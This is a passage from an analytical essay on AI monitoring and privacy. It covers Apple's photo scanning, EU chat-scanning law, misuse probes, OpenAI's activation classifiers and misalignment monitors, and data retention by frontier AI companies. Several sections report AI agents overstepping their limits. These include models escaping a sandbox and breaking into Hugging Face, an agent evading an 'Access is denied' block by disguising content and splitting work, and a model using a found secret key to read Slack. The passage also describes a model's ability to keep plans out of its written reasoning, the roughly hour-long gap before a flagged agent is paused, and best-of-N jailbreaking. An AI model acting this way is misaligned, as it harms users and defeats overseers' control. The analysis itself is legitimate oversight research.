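Hardly anyone minds that a spam filter processes every word of their mail. But the filter benefits the person whose mail it scans, whereas the advertising system benefited Google and its advertisers. Most people seem to judge machine reading by what the machine's owner does with the result. A colleague urged Nissenbaum to add this element to her theory of privacy.

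Google announced in 2017 that it would stop using Gmail messages to personalise advertisements, and said that this would bring the free service into line with its paid version for businesses. In *AI and Spying* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier suspects that Google stopped because the keyword data was too poor to be useful to marketers. He expects companies to return to scanning now that AI can understand conversations. He offers no direct evidence about Google's motives, but if he is right, privacy had little to do with the decision.

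Posner's point about sentience doesn't resolve this worry, because software can refuse an answer, lock an account or raise a price without anyone reading a word. It hardly matters to the person locked out that no human formed an opinion of them. Having no human involved may even be worse for them, because they have nobody to persuade.

Apple tried to prevent mistakes from having such consequences. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photographs being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, against a database of known child abuse images. The phone would turn each photograph into a hash, a short string of characters that stays the same when someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. It would then upload the encrypted result of the comparison. Apple could decrypt the results only after an account had about 30 matches, and an employee would then check low-resolution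 copies before the company reported anyone. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

The threshold of 30 matches is the main protection against false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly matches one photograph in a million. Someone with 100,000 photographs then has about a one in ten chance of at least one false match, but practically no chance of 30, as long as the errors are independent. Attackers can break that assumption by creating false matches deliberately. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the hashing software from an iPhone operating system and made harmless-looking pictures with matching hashes. Apple said a second check on its servers would catch them.

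A chatbot company could copy Apple and act against a user only after several flags. At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, someone with 20 exchanges a day would face λ = 0.3 wrongful flags a month. If flags arrive independently, the chance of three or more is:

P(at least 3) = 1 − e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2)

An ordinary user has about a 0.4% chance of getting three or more wrongful flags in a month, compared with 26% for at least one. But a toxicologist whose work produces an average of four wrongful flags a month would reach three in about 76% of months. Waiting for repeated flags therefore protects ordinary users well but specialists badly. It also requires the company to keep a record of earlier flags, so a monitor that stores nothing can't offer this protection.

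### Scanning private messages in the EU

European lawmakers think automated scanning can interfere with privacy even before a person looks. Since December 2020, the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, has covered webmail and messaging apps, so providers need special permission to scan private messages for child abuse material. In recital 8 of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers accept that even voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users. They allow it, under conditions, because they consider the aim important enough.

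The final text, which the Council of the EU (2026) published in July, excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Providers must tell users about the scanning, publish their error rates, and delete data on suspected abuse within 12 months. Tools that scan text must be unable to "deduce the substance of the content" and may only detect patterns that point to possible abuse.

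These rules cover messages between people, so they don't apply to an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, but the condition on text scanning is still a useful test. A probe with fixed weights can only produce its one score, whereas a language model that reads the conversation to detect child abuse can also be used to summarise what the user said about their marriage. By this standard, the text classifier in the second stage of a cascade is harder to justify than the probe in the first.

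In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to limit scanning to known or reported material, and to users whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected, according to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026). Parliament and the member states failed to agree, and the old permission to scan expired on 3 April. On 9 July, 314 members of Parliament voted to reject the member states' new version and 276 voted against rejection, according to International Business Times UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension, but the Bigger Fight Over Encrypted Messages*. Rejection required an absolute majority, which the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) gives as 360 votes, so the attempt to reject the law failed, although Parliament did exclude encrypted messages.

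Member states adopted the amended version later that month, and it applies until 3 April 2028. The German news site netzpolitik.org lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that currently scan messages voluntarily (*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026).

The EU has been negotiating a permanent law since the Commission proposed one in 2022. Talks in late September 2026 ended without agreement on scanning private chats, as Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). On 2 December, six days before negotiations were due to end, the sides still disagreed widely. The Commission and the member states wanted to make voluntary scanning permanent, while Parliament wanted compulsory scanning aimed only at suspects. Ireland, which was chairing the member states' talks, had also proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted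 messages.

Much of the dispute is about error rates. TechRadar's *Chat Control* (2026) reports that more than 600 scientists signed an open letter in December arguing that nobody can yet detect new child abuse images or grooming with an error rate below "a few percent". At 2%, a service that scanned 100 million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag 2 million of them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images, calls such objections misconceptions about how detection works, and says that scanning only suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse.

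Known images are easier to detect because software can compare them with a list. A study for the European Parliament found that existing tools recognise them accurately but are not reliable enough on new material, according to Știrile ProTV's *Parlamentul European a prelungit Chat Control până în 2028* (2026). A misuse probe has no list of forbidden conversations to compare with, so its task is more like recognising new material. Even so, Anthropic's figures suggest that error rates well below 1% are possible for at least some subjects.

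To reduce errors, the EU requires a person to confirm new material or suspected grooming before a provider may report it. This makes wrongful reports rarer, but it reduces privacy because a person sees the flagged content.

Human readers also make mistakes. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the company, which has people check such flags, closed his account and reported him. The police found no crime, but Google did not restore the account, the New York Times reported in 2022. The probe that stores nothing could not have led to the report or the closed account. It would still misjudge the photographs, however, and he would have little chance of getting anyone to correct the mistake because nobody would have seen it and there would be no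 record of it.

### Fear of being watched

Schneier writes that people who know they are under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it can happen even when no one is reading, as long as people think that someone or something might be and that they could get into trouble.

Some of the best evidence comes from the legal scholar Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), which compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Snowden's leaks in June 2013. Visits dropped abruptly after the leaks, although reading the articles was legal. But the people who stayed away had just learned about a government spy agency with human analysts, so the study cannot show how they would have reacted to a machine that could only block a page.

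Users would have little reason to be afraid if they knew that a refusal was the worst possible outcome, but they can't check this. When they see a refusal, they have to take the company's word that nobody stored the question or passed it on. A woman who suspects that her husband is poisoning her may decide not to ask about the symptoms of thallium poisoning, even if the probe would have ignored her question. This harm comes from what she believes about the monitor, so deleting the data helps only if she knows about the deletion and trusts the company.

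Keeping the probe secret would avoid the chilling effect, but users could then not object to it or choose another service. Secrecy would also lose a benefit of visible monitoring, which deters some of the people it is meant to stop.

### Pointing the search at something else

Schneier's broader argument is that AI removes the limit human labour placed on surveillance. An agent used to have to listen to the recordings from a bug in someone's living room, which limited how many people a state could spy on. Once software can understand conversations in bulk, a state can search for people planning to attend a protest as easily as for people planning a crime.

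A probe that detects one property is much narrower than the systems Schneier has in mind. Its owner can't use it to search old conversations for something else, because it doesn't store them. But the owner can replace its weights with ones that detect a different property, and the probe will then check every later conversation for that property.

Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other security researchers, including Schneier, raised this fear about Apple's plan in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). Part of their case is that people keep things on their phones that they have never shared with anyone. That part doesn't apply to a chatbot, because users have already sent their words to the company's servers. The rest of their case, which still applies, is that phone owners could not inspect the list of forbidden images, and nothing technical would have stopped Apple, or a government with power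 over Apple, from adding other kinds of pictures.

Apple promised in 2021 to refuse such demands. It postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. In an August 2023 letter, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy and child safety, adopted the critics' argument that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance.

A British case shows that a company's promise may count for little. In 2004 BT, a large internet provider, introduced a filter called Cleanfeed to block websites with child abuse images. Film studios later asked the High Court to make BT use the same technology to block Newzbin, a site that helped people find pirated films. BT fought the request and lost in 2011. The judge could order the block partly because BT already had the technology to carry it out.

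Function creep is not inevitable. Spam filters have scanned nearly all email for two decades, and in most democracies they still mainly catch spam. Users would soon notice if ordinary emails began to disappear. A change in what a probe detects is much harder to notice, because it may affect only a few people, and they can't tell from a refusal what the probe was meant to detect.

If a company stores no conversations, it is harder to detect whether a weapons probe has begun to flag trade unionists. An auditor would need to see some of the flagged conversations, or at least test the probe directly. The company can publish the number of refusals without keeping any text, but it can't work out how many were mistakes, a figure the EU requires from providers who scan messages.

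## OpenAI's activation classifiers: monitoring the model and its user at once

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, whereas the monitors that Anthropic and Google have described look for people who want help with something harmful. A month earlier, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI models had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own.

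OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the monitor as a cascade. Activation classifiers, OpenAI's name for probes, run at every token the model writes. They pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use more computation as a case moves up the cascade. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

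OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something suspicious. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the process then stops immediately, but OpenAI relies on its staff to pause it. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system detects a problem.

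Checking every token gives a classifier many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly reacts to a share f of tokens, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a classifier raised one false alarm per million tokens, a 1,000-token chatbot answer would have a 0.1% chance of triggering one. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, might write 100,000 tokens, which would raise the chance to about 9.5%. The true figure would be lower because errors tend to cluster. OpenAI's announcement gave no error rates, but people who give an agent long jobs are more likely to have harmless work escalated than people who ask short questions.

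OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the models use to do the monitored work. Anthropic's estimate for its weapons monitor was about 1%. Most of the 20% probably goes to the automated investigators rather than the probes, but it's unclear from the figure how much the investigators read. It would be enough to read one task in five if an investigator used as much compute on a task as the agent did, or every task twice if it used a tenth as much.

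### Whose traffic the monitor covers

OpenAI says it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. From 7 August it also required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. OpenAI had not yet released Astra, so this use was internal. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the coverage more broadly as "all inference with Astra", which sounds as if it includes every customer's conversation. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the cost reflected internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers.

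OpenAI expanded its monitoring when it began releasing Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a misalignment monitor "similar to the one we use internally" now also covers customers' traffic when Astra uses tools. Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what people intended. The monitor runs in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the Responses API, through which companies connect their own software to the model. It doesn't cover another interface, Chat Completions, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.

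This external monitor reads the customer's inputs and the model's outputs, actions and chain of thought, which is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI does not say whether the monitor also reads activations. OpenAI writes that the monitor "parallels" its internal system, which does read them, but the description of the external monitor mentions only text and actions. OpenAI also lists activation monitoring among the alternatives to reading chains of thought that it is still investigating.

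A separate monitor checks activations from customers' conversations for misuse. OpenAI first used activation classifiers for this purpose with GPT-5.6 Sol and a sister model, Terra, and continues to use them with Astra. The classifiers help pick out conversations about biological and chemical dangers or hacking, which a specially trained language model then reads. In higher-risk uses, they can also pause an answer as it appears on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

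### A harmful user or a disobedient agent

A misuse probe is meant to detect harmful users, whereas a misbehaviour monitor is meant to detect a model exceeding its instructions. A model that writes malware for a criminal is being misused but is not misbehaving. If an honest user asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes the backups, the agent has misbehaved without being misused.

| | Misuse monitor for customers | Misalignment monitor for customers | Internal monitor announced in August |
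|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Users seeking biological, chemical or hacking help that OpenAI forbids | A model exceeding its instructions | A model exceeding its instructions |
| Reads activations | Yes | OpenAI does not say | Yes |
| Reads text | Yes | Yes, including reasoning and actions | Yes, including reasoning and actions |
| Possible result | Blocked answer; account review, restriction or ban | Paused or ended conversation; alert to the customer | Alert to OpenAI staff, who can pause the activity |

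Both kinds of monitor use the same activations, the numbers a model computes for each new token. These numbers depend on everything the model has processed so far, including the request and any files it has opened, so its plans and the user's words aren't kept in separate sets of activations.

Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to remove duplicate invoices from a shared folder, which also contains a list of employees the company plans to dismiss. The agent opens the list and deletes 40 files. To judge whether the agent exceeded its instructions, an automated investigator has to check what the manager asked for, which files were duplicates and what the agent did with the employee list. A misuse monitor could have cleared the session quickly because nothing in it concerns weapons or hacking, but the misbehaviour monitor has to examine the company's affairs much more closely, and the investigator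 may read the names of people who never used the model.

The manager has good reason to want this monitoring, since it protects her company's files from the agent. In workplace tests that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, Astra caused outcomes such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase in 3% of cases, even when it had instructions about when to ask for approval. A misalignment monitor mostly serves the person whose work it reads, as a spam filter does, so it is easier to justify than a misuse monitor, which mainly protects other people from the user.

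The benefit to the manager depends on what happens after the classifiers flag a conversation. OpenAI can automatically pause or end a conversation that looks seriously wrong, and in some products the user can see an explanation and decide whether to resume. OpenAI says the system respects its zero data retention commitments, so it can't always give a detailed explanation. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their security teams. An alert about an agent may lead the team to the employee who was directing it.

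Monitors may come to rely more on activations because chains of thought are becoming less informative. OpenAI tested whether models could follow arbitrary rules about their own reasoning, such as alternating uppercase and lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. A model with this much control might be able to leave a forbidden plan out of its written reasoning. Tech Brew reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company can depend less and less on reading this reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

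### The employees who direct the agents

OpenAI used this kind of monitoring on its staff months before using it on its customers. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system, disclosed in March, that reviews the work of the coding agents OpenAI's employees use. The system runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, another OpenAI model. Within 30 minutes of the end of each session, it reads the full history, including the employee's messages, the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. It monitors text and is not known to have read activations.

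Over five months the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the safeguards. No real conversation reached the highest level. If there were 20 million trajectories, about one in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. OpenAI argues that showing people only the suspicious cases limits human review. It also says the monitor caught every incident that employees had reported on their own, but the company can't yet reliably measure how many cases the monitor misses.

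At that rate a reviewer would rarely see any given session, but more and more of the employees' work passes through the agents. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, worked with agents every day and used more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, so a full record of what those agents did is close to a record of the researcher's working day.

The monitor assesses the agent's behaviour, but that behaviour often results from what somebody told the agent to do. In one case reported by IT Brief UK, an agent received the message "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps that each looked harmless. OpenAI found that the developers' standing instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewrote them. If an employee's request had encouraged it instead, reviewers would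 also have been examining the employee's conduct.

This could matter a great deal to someone who wants to report wrongdoing. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to collect confidential documents about a safety problem so she can send them to a regulator. The agent's bulk copying may look like data theft and trigger an alert. That alert could reveal the engineer's plan to the security team, even though the company set up the monitor to watch the agent.

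OpenAI still has a strong case for monitoring these sessions. Its coding agents can access some of the code behind its safeguards and have sometimes tried to get around restrictions. The Hugging Face break-in showed how much damage such behaviour can do. Many employers also already log what staff do on work computers. OpenAI could reduce the risk to employees by using alerts only to correct agents and requiring separate grounds before investigating the person, but IT Brief UK mentions no such rule.

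OpenAI also used employees' past sessions to test Astra before releasing it. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with the new model, using software to imitate the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. In one flagged case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. In real use, those messages could have ended up in the monitor's record even though the colleagues who wrote them had nothing to do with the task. Replaying old tasks is a sensible way to find such problems before release, but it requires OpenAI to keep its employees' sessions after the work is done.

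### Could monitoring wrong the model?

Some philosophers ask whether the model itself could have a claim to privacy. It could only if AI systems have interests of their own, which nobody has established. MINT Lab's review of recent research, *AI Welfare*, credits Long, Sebo and Sims with showing that AI safety and AI welfare can conflict. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), they consider what common safety measures would mean for beings that matter morally. They count interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a form of surveillance, and discuss it alongside measures such as confinement, deception and shutdown. Reading a person's thoughts without consent would be a grave intrusion, so if a model is like a person in the relevant ways, probing its activations may be one too.

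The comparison with human mental privacy is weaker than it first appears. People value private thought partly because they care how others see them, and there is little reason to assume that a model does. A model also has no private life away from the machines it runs on. But people also want to think without being punished for it, and this interest might apply to a model whose developer retrains it or shuts it down because of what a probe found. In *AI Welfare Risks*, the philosopher Adrià Moret argues that reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour could harm AI systems. If he is right, what the developer does after reading the activations may matter more than the reading itself.

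Robert Long, one of the three philosophers, also warns against treating safety and welfare as opposing sides. *Understand, align, cooperate* accepts that the two are in tension but calls the choice between safety and welfare a false one, because many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect people. Probes might be an example, since a developer that wants to know whether a model is in distress may have to look inside it. Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, doubts the conflict because a takeover by AI could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems. On that view, monitoring that helps prevent a takeover could benefit AI systems as a group, though it might still wrong the model being monitored.

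In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Long discusses the danger of exploiting sentient beings as well as the danger of freeing AI systems that humans then can't control. Giving up probes now would weaken a defence against break-ins, which have already happened, to protect an interest that models may not have. Deleting activations promptly and limiting what developers may do with probe results would weaken that defence much less. Both measures would be worth having even if models have no interests, because activations also carry information about users.

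## Data retention for frontier models: who may review a flag

Deleting activations promptly does little for users if somebody keeps their prompts and the model's answers for a month. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out such a rule for businesses using its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. (Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with extra safeguards against hacking and biological misuse.) Since 9 June 2026, prompts and answers from these models have been stored for 30 days on every platform. Businesses with contracts for zero data retention could keep those terms only for older models. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

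### Attacks spread over many requests

Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some misuse doesn't show in any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If one version in 200 works, an attacker who sends 500 has a 92% chance of getting an answer. A monitor can't connect the 500 attempts unless it keeps a record of them.

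A company could stop this particular attack without storing any text, by keeping only a count of the refusals on each account. Attacks are harder to stop when no request is suspicious enough to refuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

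Suppose that each question of this kind is r times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. If the questions are independent, k of them change the odds that the account belongs to an attacker as follows:

odds after k questions = odds before × rᵏ

With one attacker in 10,000 accounts and r = 3, a single question raises the chance that the user is an attacker to about 0.03%, which is too low to justify any action. Ten such questions raise it to about 86%.

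But an honest specialist's questions aren't independent. A penetration tester may ask all ten in an afternoon for the same job, so the pattern is much weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Reading requests together helps to catch patient attackers, but security professionals still look like them.

The argument also doesn't justify a period of 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic calls for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without claiming that detection requires 30 days. An attacker who asked one question every ten days would ask only about three in a 30-day window, which in the example above would leave the chance below 0.3%. Waiting would slow the attacker down, though, since ten questions would take three months.

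### Who at Anthropic could read the stored text

Anthropic says that, by default, none of its personnel can read the retained conversations. Only a small set of approved reviewers can get access, and only through a controlled path. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot suppress or alter.

Anthropic gives a flag from its automated systems as an example of when employees can review a conversation. It doesn't list the other grounds, so employees may also be able to read conversations that weren't flagged. The log makes an improper reading easier to discover if somebody checks it, but doesn't prevent one. Eligible organisations can add their own audit logs that show this access, which is a better safeguard than relying on Anthropic to check its own staff.

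The 30-day limit does not apply to content that the automated systems have flagged or that the law requires Anthropic to keep. The retention page gives no end date for flagged content. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged material for up to two years. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, describes 30 days as a minimum and exempts content "subject to a safety investigation", a category that may be narrower than flagged content.

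Most flags may be wrong, but as the retention page is worded, even an incorrect flag lifts the deletion deadline. A toxicologist's harmless conversation could therefore be kept after ordinary ones are deleted because a classifier misjudged it.

### The customers' objections

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Adding another supplier that holds sensitive data meant notifying their own clients and rewriting contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or reports on drug safety. They already had staff trained and cleared to review such material, while Anthropic's reviewers were outsiders.

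In Europe, keeping the data with the provider is also awkward to approve under the General Data Protection Regulation and the rules for health and financial records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, keeps some of its puzzles secret so that developers can't train on them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 rather than expose these puzzles. Anthropic says it never trains on business data without explicit permission, but the puzzles are safer if Anthropic doesn't have them.

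In a risk report in August, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not do the same, but it called retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span many requests. OpenAI announced within about a week that it would not adopt such a rule.

Less than a month after the risk report, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention on the Fable models while it prepared a replacement for the rule. Although its real-time classifiers still checked these customers' traffic, the concession suggests that Anthropic considered retention less essential for them than it had claimed, or that it was more worried about losing them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell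 shares to the public.

### Two ways to keep the developer's staff out

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Both companies let software read conversations over time and promise that their own employees won't.

In the version of OpenAI's system for customers with zero data retention, prompts and responses stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content and encrypts it with keys the customer controls. In both versions, automated systems examine related interactions together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

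Anthropic's system saves prompts and responses in storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Google, and Anthropic deletes its temporary copies. The 30-day requirement still applies. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software checks the stored text in "occasional 15-minute scans". If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts, but includes no prompts or responses. The customer's security team looks up the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

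| | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What software reads it | OpenAI's automated monitoring | Anthropic's automated monitoring, which Amazon or Google operates in some versions |
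| Who receives the flag | The customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets its category and severity | The customer gets a Safety Case; Anthropic gets an alert without the content |
| Who may read the conversation | The customer's staff; OpenAI's staff if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |
| Who can impose a sanction | OpenAI can act on the signal | The customer decides how to respond; Anthropic's announcement leaves its own role open |
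| Exceptions | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material for manual review, and can withdraw these terms from a customer | A customer has to opt in to its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review |

Suppose a thief steals an engineer's login at a bank and spends a week asking a model about the bank's payment software, remote access and ways to delete logs. With Anthropic's system, the bank's security team receives a case, opens the transcripts, finds that the engineer was on holiday and cancels the login. With OpenAI's system, the bank can do the same, but OpenAI also receives a signal that might amount to "cyberattack, high severity". OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account, and it doesn't say it will wait for the bank to finish investigating.

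OpenAI can thus still punish customers without being able to read their conversations. This protects the public better if the customer does nothing, but it makes false alarms harder to correct. Customers who want to appeal can choose to share relevant information, but a law firm may be unable to do so without exposing a client's secrets. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, lists appeals among the challenges of such designs.

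Anthropic gets an alert as well as the customer, Metz reported in November from an interview with Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for frontier models. The company's September announcement, which described flags going "directly to the customer", had made its design seem more different from OpenAI's than it is. The remaining difference is that OpenAI explicitly reserves a decision about enforcement for itself, whereas Anthropic gives the first decision to the customer and hasn't explained in its announcement what it would do if it disagreed.

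### When no employee can see the conversation

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". This is an overstatement, because zero data retention leaves nothing to read after the request. The new system keeps a month of conversations in a cloud account, where an intruder, a dishonest administrator or a court could get access to them.

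In 2025, the court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never had their logs. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a suit against the AI company could reach logs on a customer's servers. Opponents in a lawsuit could also demand those logs directly from the customer.

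The same article distinguishes "our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it". Software has to read the text to find a pattern in it, even if the customer holds the encryption key. In Anthropic's guide to customer-managed keys, *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, the customer creates a key in Amazon's key service and then gives Anthropic access to it. According to Anthropic, the customer's cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key, and the customer keeps full control of it. This lets the customer notice unusual access and should let it cut Anthropic off, but monitoring the conversations still requires decrypting them.

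Whether that is a loss of privacy depends on what the software can do with the stored text. Software that reads a month of stored text can search it for something new after an update, including text written before anyone thought of looking, while a probe that stores nothing can't. Both companies say they want to catch serious misuse, but neither had published its exact criteria when it announced its system. A bank can't learn what the software is looking for by holding the keys.

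Tetali argues that technical checks give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and his talk covers two that could help here. Confidential computing runs software in a protected part of a machine that the machine's owner can't inspect. Remote attestation gives an outsider cryptographic evidence of which software is running there. A bank could use this evidence to confirm that the monitoring software was the version it had approved. Each update would need a new approval, though, and Tetali lists software updates among the challenges.

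OpenAI is also running early tests of what it calls private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while the model processes them. A probe could still work in such a system if it ran inside the protected environment and only its score left it.

An AI company could learn of a break-in at a bank from labels alone, such as a sudden run of alerts for stolen logins, before the bank has told its regulator. Labels still reveal much less than the conversations would, and for the bank the new systems are a large improvement on the June rule. Wells Fargo's security chief wrote that "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection", which is more accurate than "complete privacy". The employee who wrote the prompts may not see the change as an improvement, since the person reading them now works for the same employer.

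### Customers as their own investigators

If the customer is the one misusing the model, sending them the flag warns the wrongdoer. A company that breaks into computers for paying clients would receive the Safety Case, see which transcripts had triggered it, and learn what to avoid next time. By contrast, banks in the United States that suspect money laundering report it to the government and may not tell the customer.

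This objection is weak in the cases Anthropic emphasises most. A bank wants to know if a thief is using its logins or an agent has broken into one of its databases. Its own staff can investigate better than Anthropic could, because they know who was on holiday and whether somebody had permission to test the payment system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A victim whose credentials the attackers had used would have strong reason to investigate.

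The incentives are worse when the suspect is a senior manager, or when admitting a breach would bring fines and bad publicity. The security team might then close the case as a false alarm. Anthropic receives information about the cases, so it could notice that one customer produces many alerts and dismisses all of them. But it can't check the dismissals against the transcripts, so it would have to act on suspicion or ask for the text.

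Customers also need people to review the flags. Neither company's announcement of its system gave a false-alarm rate, so a buyer can't use it to work out how many reviewers it needs. If the software flagged one agent session in 20,000, roughly the rate of moderate alerts in OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents, a bank with 400,000 sessions a month would have 20 cases to review. At one in 200, it would have 2,000, and tired reviewers might dismiss real attacks along with the false alarms.

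In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues that designs like OpenAI's are entirely feasible but hard to verify. He thinks zero data retention moves the burden of collecting evidence to the customer. A customer that deletes its logs too early, or never learns to search them, may have no way to find out what happened.

OpenAI's developer documentation from late November describes "Safety Retention", under which OpenAI can deny a particular customer zero data retention on a model if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation. The promise that no employee reads flagged conversations therefore holds only while OpenAI lets the customer keep zero data retention.

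OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing beforehand. This is fair to an honest company, which can stop sending confidential material. It also gives a company that is misusing the model time to move elsewhere, although its misuse through that account would probably stop.

Both companies reduce the risk by offering these terms only to organisations they consider eligible. Letting a large, regulated bank review its own flags is much safer than letting an unknown hacking firm do so, which is why Anthropic's program for security professionals normally requires retention and human review. For doubtful cases in between, an outside reviewer with a duty of confidentiality could read the flagged transcripts and tell the AI company only whether the customer's explanation was true. This would cost money and give one more outsider access, but neither side would have to trust the other's account. Neither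 company proposed this when it announced its system.

### What the companies had released by late November

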